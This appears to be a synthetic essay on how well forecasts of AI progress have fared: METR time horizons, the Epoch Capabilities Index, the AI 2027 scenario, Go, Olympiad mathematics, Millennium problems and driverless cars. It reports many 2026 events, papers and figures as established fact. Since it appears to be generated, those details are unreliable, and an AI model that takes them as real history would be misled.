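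A tenfold increase in time horizon also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models passed through the easy range in roughly 2023 and 2024, so steady progress could have looked like a speed-up. This can't explain the fast growth since then, because the leading models are well beyond 30 minutes.

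### One scale for many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index covers more kinds of work. Todd describes it in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* as a combination of 37 benchmarks. Each benchmark is useful only for a while, because early models score near zero on it and later ones near 100%, but a statistician can link benchmarks that overlap in time into a longer series.

Epoch AI does this with a method that exam boards use to compare different papers. In the version that it used for a related mathematics index, the chance that a model answers a question correctly is

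p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A program estimates all of these together. Epoch AI then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

That scale is arbitrary, so a model that scores 150 isn't 15% more capable than one that scores 130. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a forum post, compares the index to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 may not be the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. The post also suggests that two indicators may speed up together because they share a measurement flaw, in which case their agreement isn't independent evidence of a real speedup.

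Epoch AI has found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Adding 6 points a year to the best score in September 2024, which was 136.6, would have given a forecast of about 147 for June 2026. Reasoning models reached 147 in April 2025, about 14 months early, and the best score in June 2026 was 162.5.

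People couldn't date the change precisely even afterwards. Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that growth in the index sped up by 90% in April 2024, some months before the first reasoning model, and that growth in METR's horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024. Todd observes that the faster trend seems to have begun while people were saying pretraining had hit a wall.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested how well eight types of curve would have forecast AI progress. It fitted each curve to the earlier part of each data series and checked it against the later part, then added one more AI model to the earlier part and repeated the test. For the index, time horizons and mathematics scores, two straight lines worked best, one for reasoning models and one for other models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several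 accelerating curves did almost as well, so the future rate of progress remained uncertain.

Progress on a fourth indicator, WeirdML, did not speed up. WeirdML tests machine-learning tasks but allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers haven't focused on in reinforcement learning. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the data might not show a change even if there was one. Epoch AI warns that the three indicators on which progress did speed up mostly measure programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. Abilities that are harder to check may not have improved as fast.

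### What a wrong growth rate costs

Suppose the best model has a time horizon of one hour, and a forecaster uses METR's original seven-month doubling time when the true doubling time is 3.6 months. The table shows the horizon each doubling time gives.

| Time ahead | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.3 hours | 10 hours | 3-fold |
| 2 years | 10.8 hours | 102 hours | 9-fold |
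| 3 years | 35 hours | 1,024 hours | 29-fold |

The error doubles every 7.4 months. After one year, the forecaster expects a model that can do a morning's work, but the actual model can do more than a day's work. After two years, the forecaster expects less than a day and a half of work, but the actual model can do two and a half weeks' work.

The error in the date grows more slowly. The horizon has to double 7.4 times to reach 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. That takes 52 months at the slower rate and 27 at the faster one. Reaching an eight-hour horizon takes 21 months at the slower rate and 11 at the faster one. In both cases, the capability arrives after about half the predicted wait, so planners have 25 months less than they expected for the longer horizon and 10 months less for the shorter one.

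Cotra's own forecast shows how this happens even to someone who knows the trend may have changed. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Because recent growth had looked faster, she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40. Doubling every 3.6 months from the release of the five-hour model would have given about 63 hours, well above her 80th percentile.

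By March, after the Opus 4.6 result, Cotra was guessing that the year-end horizon would exceed 100 hours if anyone could still measure it. She also wondered whether time horizons still made sense for tasks that long. A team can divide a month-long software project into pieces more easily than it can divide an hour of debugging. If AI agents can divide long projects in the same way, a system that reliably completes two-week tasks might work on projects of almost any length. The forecaster's choice of threshold would then matter much less than it appears to on the curve.

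### How fast AI 2027 turned out to be

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, combined trend lines with a story in the style of Kokotajlo's earlier one. In the story, AI fully automates programming and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. In February 2026, the project graded its numerical predictions for 2025 and estimated that progress was moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Preliminary data in July raised the estimate to about 75%.

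The overall figure combines very different results. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, the set of software bugs, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score rose only to 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. But OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion. The overall figure also depends on the method of averaging. Averaging by category gave 58% to 66%, while treating every prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

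One of the scenario's graphs contained a mistake, so its forecast of time horizons is hard to score. The 80% horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace that the group's model should have predicted, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the published line. In August 2025, a commenter on *tdko's Shortform* pointed out that the published line reached four hours at the end of that year, while GPT-5 had just scored 25 minutes. The commenter doubted that any model would reach four hours by then, and none did.

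January 2027 was 21 months after the scenario was published. At 65% of the predicted speed, 21 months of progress would take 32 months, so the events that the scenario placed between January and December 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, they would run from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. In February, the AI Futures Project expected growth in compute and staff to slow, and shifted its adjusted range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

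These dates depend on the assumptions that one percentage applies to everything in the scenario and that the later, stranger events follow from the earlier ones as described. Good scores on the revenue and coding forecasts for 2025 can't confirm the scenario's predictions about superintelligence.

### The break of 2026

The trend in pretraining loss also changed. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the data and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

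overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives GPT-4's loss as about 0.91 and that of a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics as about 0.76. At the old rate, getting from one to the other would have taken almost seven years from GPT-4's release, until about the start of 2030. OpenAI did it in under four. The range in which Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities begins at about 0.70. From 0.76, it is nearly three years away at the old rate and less than five months away at the new one.

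How sharply the trend broke depends on how one draws the trend lines. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as four to ten times. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, partly because its loss had already been falling in earlier years, while OpenAI's was almost flat.

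gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steep part of the curve shows OpenAI catching up, and extending it into 2027 would be a mistake. However, Pachocki thinks a similar wave of advances in pretraining is conceivable as early as 2027.

Like the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's own capability index shows no matching break in 2026. In a note of 5 December, three METR researchers offered a hypothesis that might explain this. Models differ in their loss and in how well they use a long output to work through a problem, and that skill can raise benchmark scores while loss barely changes. OpenAI's models may have improved mainly in one of these ways in some years and mainly in the other later. If the researchers are right, a forecaster who follows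 only one of the indicators will sometimes see no change during a period of rapid progress.

### When AI speeds up the research

A growth rate fitted to past data reflects the research effort of those years. If AI now does part of the research, future effort will depend on how capable AI has become, and the old rate will be too low.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether this had begun. According to the summary in Davidson's *Updates from METR report* (2026), progress at Anthropic had sped up roughly twofold, and METR guessed that AI was the main reason. Growth in training compute had not sped up. METR also thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025.

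Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR adds that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine the evidence.

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist proposes one such interpretation in a late 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024). On this view, the 2024 break in the index was mostly a change in OpenAI's models, and Anthropic's rate of improvement didn't double until late 2025. Anthropic may have just benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later, in which case nobody needs to credit AI researchers for the speedup. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart of Anthropic's models in several ways and found that the apparent break depended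 on which models were included. The data also fitted a single jump with the Mythos models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before.

The explanations lead to different forecasts. If reinforcement learning caused the change, progress may continue in a straight line at the new rate. If AI assistance caused it, each advance helps to produce the next and the curve bends upwards. For example, a hypothetical index rising by 14 points a year would gain 28 points in two years. If research speed doubled immediately and again a year later, the index would gain 28 points in the first year and 56 in the second, for a total of 84, three times as much. Both forecasts fit the data equally well for the years before AI assistance mattered, so historical data can't show which is right.

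After the report, Davidson considers this feedback more likely than before, but far from certain. Extra research labour may stop helping once researchers run short of compute for experiments. Some algorithms may work only in very large training runs, which labour can't replace. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next twelve months, but it wasn't confident. Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

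### Benchmarks and real work

All these trends may also measure the wrong thing. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark horizons with data that OpenAI and Google have published about how AI performs on their own staff's work. At 80% success, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the original *AI 2027* scenario, the ratios were 111 and 114.

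Naam calculates a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model on 1 September 2026, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about 12 minutes. He also finds that OpenAI's estimate grew much more slowly from June to October than the trends predict. He thinks benchmarks leave out much of what makes real work difficult because their designers choose tasks that a program can mark.

METR's results partly support him. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models in the November update did worse on tasks that require judgment. METR asked the models to design new AI tests, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. METR had also warned that its tasks are "cleaner" than real jobs, and that time horizons probably differ by several orders of magnitude across all valuable work.

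But Naam's ratios have weaknesses too. The 26.7-hour horizon comes from converting index scores into time horizons, not from a measurement by METR, and it lies in the range where METR considers even direct measurements unreliable. Naam acknowledges the objection that the index may not be the ideal measure. He also lists the objection that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, but he has little data to test this because Anthropic has published much less about its internal use.

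Differences in how long humans take on the tasks could also explain part of the gap. METR's testers come to each task without background knowledge, like a new contractor. An engineer who knows the code might do the same task in a fraction of the time, so the same AI would have a shorter horizon if a company measured it against its own engineers' times.

Naam's objections also include impossible tasks. Suppose the AI can't complete 15% of the tasks staff give it, however short they are, for instance because it has no access to a file it needs. To reach 80% overall, it would have to succeed at 94% of the rest. With GPT-5's success curve, this alone would shorten the 80% horizon by a factor of more than five. If 20% of the tasks were impossible, even a model that never failed at the others would have an 80% horizon of zero.

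A constant gap between benchmarks and real work would delay a forecast without changing the growth rate. Closing a 33-fold gap takes five doublings, or about 18 months at 3.6 months each. If Naam is right that the internal horizon is also growing more slowly, the delay will keep lengthening. His evidence covers only four months, which is less than one doubling time in METR's first trend.

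## Games, mathematics and creative work

An index that combines dozens of benchmarks can rise steadily while one field it covers advances much faster. Go, mathematics and image generation are three such fields. In each, progress came years or decades earlier than most published forecasts predicted.

### Go, and the games that followed

In 1997, after a computer had beaten the world chess champion, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told *The New York Times* that it might take a hundred years for one to beat people at Go. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, one of the best Go programs, told *Wired* that it might take ten years, though he didn't like making predictions. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one in March 2016, less than two years later.

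In Go, a weaker player can start with extra stones on the board, and the number needed for a fair game measures the gap in skill. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom noted that programs had been improving by about one amateur rank a year, which is worth roughly one stone, and wrote that at this rate they might beat the world champion in about a decade. But the program Crazy Stone had already beaten professionals of the highest rank with four extra stones, in 2013 and again in 2014. Closing a four-stone gap at one stone a year would have taken until 2018, two years later than the actual date of 2016, whereas Bostrom's estimate was about eight years late. The evidence for the 2018 date was thin, since it rested on two games with no visible progress between them.

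AlphaGo didn't follow the trend either. It won most of its games against Crazy Stone even after giving it a four-stone handicap, a jump of about four years of progress in one step. An early sign was public in December 2014, when researchers, including several from DeepMind, described a neural network that picked the expert's move 55% of the time and beat an older program in 97% of games without looking ahead.

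Even in January 2016, when DeepMind announced that AlphaGo had beaten the European champion the previous October, the public numbers favoured Lee. In the Elo system, a player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

DeepMind rated the October version of AlphaGo at about 3,140, and Lee's rating was about 3,500, which implied that AlphaGo had an 11% chance of winning each game. DeepMind later rated the version that played Lee at 3,739, which raises the chance to about 80%. Lee had expected to lose one game at most, but he was judging the weaker October version.

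The results in StarCraft II and Dota 2 were less clear-cut. DeepMind's AlphaStar fell just short at StarCraft in 2019, three years before the date in the 2016 survey of researchers, and DeepMind stopped there. In Dota 2, a video game between teams of five, OpenAI's program lost both its matches against professionals in August 2018. The following April it beat the reigning world champions 2–0, in a restricted version with 17 of the game's more than 100 characters. OpenAI attributed the improvement mainly to eight times as much training, which brought the program's experience to about 45,000 years of play. OpenAI could extrapolate from the rise in the program's rating during training, while outsiders had only the two defeats on which to base a forecast.

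Each of those programs learned a single game. Cotra's forecasts for 2026 address a newer question, whether a general model can pick up an unfamiliar game, and they have done reasonably well. In January she gave an 80% chance that, by the end of the year, a model would play Pokémon or something equally hard as well as a typical ten-year-old. She gave a 20% chance that a model would match a top player with 50 hours' practice at Slay the Spire 2, a strategic card game. In her August review on Planned Obsolescence (2026), she counted the first as achieved, after Claude Fable finished a Pokémon game in about 50 hours. The second was still far off. With a lot of help designed for the game, AI agents in one project won six of ten attempts at the easiest setting and none of 21 at a slightly harder one.

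### The Olympiad wager

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets school pupils six problems over two days, each marked out of seven, and gives gold medals to about one contestant in twelve. In November 2021 Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, discussed when AI would reach gold-medal standard. Christiano expected AI to progress more smoothly than Yudkowsky did, with fewer sudden jumps, and they wanted a question whose answer would favour one view over the other within a few years.

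*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records two forecasts of whether an AI built before the International Mathematical Olympiad would be able to win gold in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano put the chance below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%.

Christiano had raised his estimate after looking up old problems and medal thresholds. Some problems are nearly mechanical, and four solutions out of six are sometimes enough for gold. AI would also have four annual attempts, so it might need only one lucky set of problems. He was more confident that AI would not solve the hardest problem, giving it less than a 4% chance of doing so. Yudkowsky offered little argument for his estimate and said he would have to look into the question before raising it.

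Some readers thought both men's forecasts were too low. One guessed that most people working in deep learning would put the chance above 16%. Another, a former silver medallist who had served on the jury of a similar contest, argued that software could already solve most of the geometry problems by brute algebra, and put the chance of AI solving the easier combinatorics problems by 2024 at more than 50%. A play-money market on the question stood at 58% until one reader, who thought that was too high, bet it down to 40% because the bet seemed "a steal on the merits".

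Christiano proposed to settle the wager in reputation, measured in bits. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(16/8) = 1 bit, so an observer who had trusted the two men equally would then give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano. If none did, Christiano would gain log₂(92/84), about an eighth of a bit. He later added that it would be reasonable not to update much either way, because neither of them had thought carefully about the question.

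| Contest | Best AI result | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Silver level, 28 points of 42 | People translated the problems into a formal language, and some took the system up to three days |
| 2025 | Gold level, 35 points | Ordinary language, two sessions of 4.5 hours |
| 2026 | 42 points, by several systems | The 2026 problems included a hardest problem that AI solved |

The wording caused some argument because Yudkowsky had spoken of the capability existing by the end of 2025, while Christiano, in a comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, insisted that the AI be built before the contest. OpenAI announced its 2025 result within days of the exam, so its unreleased model almost certainly met both conditions.

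Yudkowsky won, but he had put the odds at about five to one against. Taking the two limits as their forecasts, his Brier penalty is 0.71 and Christiano's is 0.85, so both did far worse than a 50% forecast would have. Yudkowsky's forecast was more accurate, but the wager doesn't show that either of them could have warned a planner.

The route to gold also differed from the one Christiano had imagined. He had raised his estimate because the problems might happen to suit specialised tools, and the 2024 silver did come from systems built for mathematics. But *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes OpenAI's Alexander Wei, who said that the gold came from a general reasoning model rather than a "narrow, task-specific methodology". Christiano was right, by one year, in doubting that AI would solve the hardest problem. Every AI system failed problem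 6 in 2025. Cotra then gave an 80% chance that AI would solve the hardest problem of 2026, and it did.

An AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) became much easier to predict after July 2024, when the silver-level systems missed gold by one point. Some people had predicted it earlier. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes a bet made after the release of GPT-4, when the best language models still made elementary reasoning mistakes.

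### FrontierMath from 2% to 94%

Professional mathematicians wrote the FrontierMath problems for Epoch AI, which kept nearly all of them private so that developers couldn't train on them. Each problem has a definite answer, often a large number, that a program can check. The best score rose from about 2% when the benchmark appeared in November 2024 to about 25% after OpenAI announced o3 that December, 40.7% at the end of 2025, and 94% by September 2026.

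A careful forecaster in January 2026 would have converted the scores to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), before extending the trend, because percentages can't rise in a straight line forever. A line through the first score and the one at the end of 2025 gives about 86% for mid-September. Starting the line from o3's score, a few weeks later, gives about 53%. Both starting points were defensible. The first treats the jump to o3 as normal progress, and the second treats it as a single event that wouldn't recur.

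Either number would have been more useful than the forecasts published in 2025, though those forecasters didn't have the year-end score. Todd had expected a score of 97%, but not until 2030. By his own account, he hadn't expected models to saturate the benchmark so quickly. He also made a more important assumption, that there might be a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having "genuinely novel insights".

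### Open problems

In May 2026 an OpenAI model settled a question Paul Erdős posed in 1946 about points at equal distances in a plane. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, calls it the first somewhat famous problem that a language model had resolved. OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations followed in September, so Todd's gap, if it existed at all, lasted only months.

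The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a flow that starts smooth can "blow up", meaning that its speed somewhere grows without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a vortex that spirals inward and stretches until this happens. A group of about 10,000 AI agents found the proof about 88 hours after the effort began. Another model then spent 17 hours writing it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that people still need to check whether the statement in Lean matches the question mathematicians asked.

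The proof stands and answers the question as worded by the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description, told Quanta he was "thrilled that the problem was solved". OpenAI's fluid is driven by a smooth outside force, which the official wording allows, but Scientific American points out that most experts leave this force out when they state the problem. Two mathematicians, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, largely resolved this concern on 20 November. Using AI heavily, they proved that a fluid can blow up with no outside force, and supplied a Lean version. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, finds the general strategy clear but thinks the paper needs more work to be a professionally written proof.

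OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the prize, and the institute pays only after journal publication and a two-year waiting period. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) also requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal, as well as an AI "operating independently". Its 17 forecasters had a median of December 2035 in June 2026. The question may stay open for years even though the capability arrived in September 2026. Independence is also hard to judge, because OpenAI's staff chose the problem variants, moved agents between problems, and passed useful ideas from one group of agents to another. Both AI-assisted teams also relied heavily on a strategy that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed largely without AI.

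Inside knowledge of OpenAI's new model didn't help much in predicting what it could do. On 1 September, prompted by a rumour that turned out to be partly wrong, the company set the model to work on all the open Millennium problems. "We didn't expect it to solve any," said OpenAI researcher Noam Brown (The Pioneer, *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem*, 2026). The Navier-Stokes proof was finished four days later. Three months earlier, Howlett's *The million-dollar race to ‘blow up’ math’s hardest equations* (2026) had reported on results that seemed to "challenge AI’s promise" in this area and to favour a more human approach. That approach did work, but it was AI agents that completed it.

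A few forecasts came closer. In July 2025 a small play-money market, *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?*, put a 55% chance on AI solving one between 2025 and 2029. That November, forecasters gave a 38% chance on isinlor (2020), *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*, though that question was about who would solve the next problem, not when. People who considered one famous problem at a time may have underestimated the chance that any would be solved, because six were open. If each had an independent 5% chance of being solved in a given year, the chance that at least one would be solved was 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26%.

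Expectations remained too low even after the September result. Williams reports that superforecasters gave a 10% chance to another Millennium problem being solved before the end of 2026. On 20 November, the day he released the fluid results, Alpöge also published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, is a claim about where a certain function equals zero, which determines how closely the prime numbers follow their expected pattern. Alpöge's proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and by the next day independent mathematicians had verified it with several different proof-checkers. Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians and an early user of AI in research, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

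The date may be slightly weaker evidence about AI than it seems. Alessandro Maria Masullo had shared a 900-page draft proof, written without AI, with other mathematicians months earlier. If that proof is correct, the hypothesis was about to be proved without AI anyway, and Tao, in choosing his date, misjudged progress in mathematics as well as in AI.

It is also unclear how much new insight Alpöge's proof contains. Tao said in March that such a proof would surely need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant fields. His first impression in November was that it draws on the full power of existing theories, and mathematicians will need months to extract the main ideas. Todd may still be right that novel insight is harder for AI than difficult calculation, but he wrongly assumed that AI would need such insight to solve famous problems.

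### The expected order of automation

Until about 2021, the common view was that machines would take over physical work first and creative work last. In 2013 the Oxford researchers Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated the probability that computers would be able to do each of 702 occupations, perhaps within a decade or two. Their estimate was 79% for truck drivers and 4% for writers, though they counted both delicate manual work and creativity as obstacles to automation. AI researchers in the 2016 survey had similar expectations. They predicted that machines would be able to fold laundry by 2022, drive a truck by 2027 and write a bestselling book by 2049.

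Altman admitted the mistake in April 2022, when OpenAI introduced DALL·E 2, a program that makes pictures from written descriptions. He said that the conventional wisdom a decade earlier was that AI would do physical work first, then cognitive work, and then perhaps one day creative work, and that it now looked as if the order would be reversed. His March 2021 essay still partly followed the old order, because it predicted that AI would make new scientific discoveries only in the decades after it took on assembly-line work. The new theorems came within six years of the essay, before the date he had given for assembly-line work.

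Image generation improved fastest. One common measure compares the statistics of generated pictures with those of real photographs, and lower scores are better. On a standard test, the best score for text-to-image programs fell from about 18 to about 7 between January 2021 and May 2022. Someone could have extended this trend, but it was barely a year old, and no particular score marks the point at which a picture is good enough for a magazine to buy.

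In June 2022, DALL·E 2 often put objects in the wrong place, and some of Scott Alexander's readers thought this showed a basic lack of understanding. Alexander bet one of them that by June 2025 a program would correctly draw at least three of five elaborate scenes, such as a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder holding a key in its beak. He declared victory after three months but had to withdraw the claim because the pictures weren't accurate enough. He won the bet by the deadline in 2025, with an image generator from OpenAI.

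Longer works have come more slowly. In February 2024 OpenAI showed video clips of up to a minute made by its program Sora. Two years later Cotra gave an 80% chance that, by the end of 2026, AI would turn one paragraph of instructions into a four-minute video with two characters, a somewhat coherent plot and no glaring visual errors. By mid-August the best examples she and her AI assistants could find were simpler, such as fish swimming around, though she thought the forecast was on track. She gave only a 20% chance that AI would make a film of more than ten minutes that she couldn't easily tell from a festival entry.

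She was also unimpressed by AI agents' prose, and thought it might still keep them from writing a publishable mathematics paper in 2026. The reversal that Altman described has therefore happened for single images, but only partly for creative work as a whole. A forecaster who switched in 2022 to predicting that AI would take over all creative jobs first would have overcorrected.

### When a program can check the answer

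AI progressed quickly in Go and mathematics partly because software can check the results. The rules of Go determine who has won, and a program can compare a numerical answer with the correct one or check a proof in Lean. A developer can therefore use reinforcement learning on millions of attempts without paying anyone to mark them. AlphaGo first learned from human games and then improved by playing itself. In 2017 its successor, AlphaGo Zero, became stronger than AlphaGo without using any human games.

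But this explanation doesn't predict when a capability will arrive. Computers could determine who had won a game of Go long before 1997, when Hut gave his estimate of a hundred years. Progress came when developers found training methods that could use the result, and a forecaster would have had to predict those methods separately. The Olympiad gold fits the explanation only partly, because OpenAI's model wrote its proofs in prose. Wei said in his announcement that marking proofs several pages long required going beyond clear-cut, easily verified rewards.

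Creative work doesn't fit this pattern. No program can decide whether a picture is beautiful, and the image generators of 2022 learned mostly from hundreds of millions of pictures that people had already made and captioned, rather than by trial and reward. Training added random noise to these pictures, and the models learned to remove it using the captions as a guide. This suggests that a very large supply of finished human examples can also make a capability arrive early. Such a supply isn't sufficient either, since people have written far more prose than any model could need, and Cotra still finds the models' prose poor.

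The first condition also affects which predictions people make. Cotra notes that she chose her milestones partly because they were easy to specify, which makes them disproportionately easy for AI. Organisers of forecasting contests also need a clear test to settle each question, and developers can often train on such a test. Planning a wedding for a hundred guests has no clear test. Cotra gave this a 20% chance in 2026 too, and in August she judged AI to be nowhere near it.

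## Driving, radiology, robots and office work

Most jobs combine tasks that have a clear test with tasks that nobody has written down, and some mistakes hurt people. From 2015 onwards, company heads and researchers predicted that AI would soon take over whole jobs, such as driving a taxi or reading medical scans. Most of the dates they gave passed with people still doing the work, although by then software could do a large part of it.

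### Driverless cars

Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla, predicted in December 2015 that cars would be able to drive themselves completely in about two years. In October 2016 he promised a demonstration drive from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In April 2019 he said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis, or driverless taxis, on the road in 2020. Tesla missed all three dates. It opened a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, with an employee supervising from the front passenger seat. It later began running cars without a supervisor, and by October 2026 these had covered about 3.3 million miles.

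Other carmakers made similar promises. Ford said in 2016 that it would have cars without steering wheels or pedals in a taxi service by 2021, but dropped the plan in 2022. General Motors said in 2017 that it would run driverless taxis in large cities in 2019. Its subsidiary Cruise started charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in 2022, but one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in 2023, and General Motors closed Cruise the next year. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) reviews 20 predictions by executives that he collected in 2017. Eighteen had come due by the end of 2025, and he counts none of them as fulfilled.

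Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving project, came closest to what the carmakers had promised, but in small steps. Waymo (2020) counts a trip through Austin in October 2015 as the first driverless ride on public roads. The passenger, who was blind, rode in a small car with a top speed of 25 miles an hour. According to Bloomberg News' *Waymo begins fully driverless rides in Arizona* (2020), a few hundred selected customers near Phoenix began riding without a safety driver in the summer of 2019, after agreeing not to discuss the rides publicly.

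Waymo opened this service to the public in October 2020. It had a little over 300 minivans in an area of about 50 square miles, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Begins Fully Driverless Rides for All Arizona Customers*. Waymo added San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, and by November 2026 it was giving more than half a million rides a week.

Whether someone in late 2015 would have been right to expect driverless cars within five years depends on what they meant.

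| Prediction for late 2020 | Verdict |
|---|---|
| A car carries a passenger on public roads with no driver | Right, and it had already happened |
| Anyone in one area can hail a driverless car | Right, but only just |
| Driverless taxis serve several large cities | About three years too early |
| Driverless cars do a noticeable share of all driving | Wrong, and still not true in 2026 |
| A car can drive itself anywhere, in any conditions | Wrong, and still not true in 2026 |

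The fourth verdict is based on mileage. From 2021 to 2024, people drove about 4,400 miles for every driverless mile that Waymo covered in the same places. Waymo has grown quickly since, but its share of miles is still well under 1%.

Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers do. Companies must report minor scrapes that most drivers don't, so the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that insurers fund, counted only the crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). Waymo's cars had 64 of these in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, so the Phoenix results would have been a poor forecast for San Francisco.

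IIHS also found 81% fewer crashes with injuries. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports nearly the same figure from Waymo itself, 82% over more than 270 million miles. Neither figure shows whether the cars prevent deaths. About 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles driven in the United States, so at the average rate only about three people would die over 270 million miles, too few for a useful comparison. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), told Sataua that Waymo also keeps changing its software, so many of those miles were driven by cars running older versions.

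Waymo lost its freeway service in California despite a good average safety record. It began offering the public driverless freeway rides there in November 2025, paused them in May 2026 after incidents around roadworks, and brought them back gradually from late July. On 5 November, three of its cars drove into a stretch of Route 101 closed for construction, and another tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. Nobody was hurt, but on 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety" and banned it.

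Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides everywhere. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, though Potter counts 15 areas in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. A forecasting question about Waymo's first public freeway rides would have resolved as "yes" in November 2025, even though Waymo no longer offered them a year later.

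### Rodney Brooks's cautious dates

Brooks, who co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, was far more cautious than the carmakers. On 1 January 2018 he published predictions about cars, robots and space travel with dates attached, and he has graded them every year since. He thinks they have held up well and were, if anything, slightly too optimistic.

Rodney Brooks's predictions are easier to get right than they look. In most of them he says an event will happen "no earlier than" a certain year, so they fail only if the event comes early. For example, he predicted that the first freeway lane reserved for driverless cars would open no earlier than 2021. No such lane exists, so the prediction counts as correct, but it would also have been correct if he had chosen 2018.

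The prediction most at risk was that no large US city would have a driverless taxi service that let riders choose their pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. Brooks concedes that by the end of 2024 Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this". He doesn't count it as a miss, because Waymo's cars still depend on people. *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, from mid-2026, describes three groups of these people: agents who talk to passengers, remote staff who tell a stuck car what to do, and gig workers who come to close a door left open.

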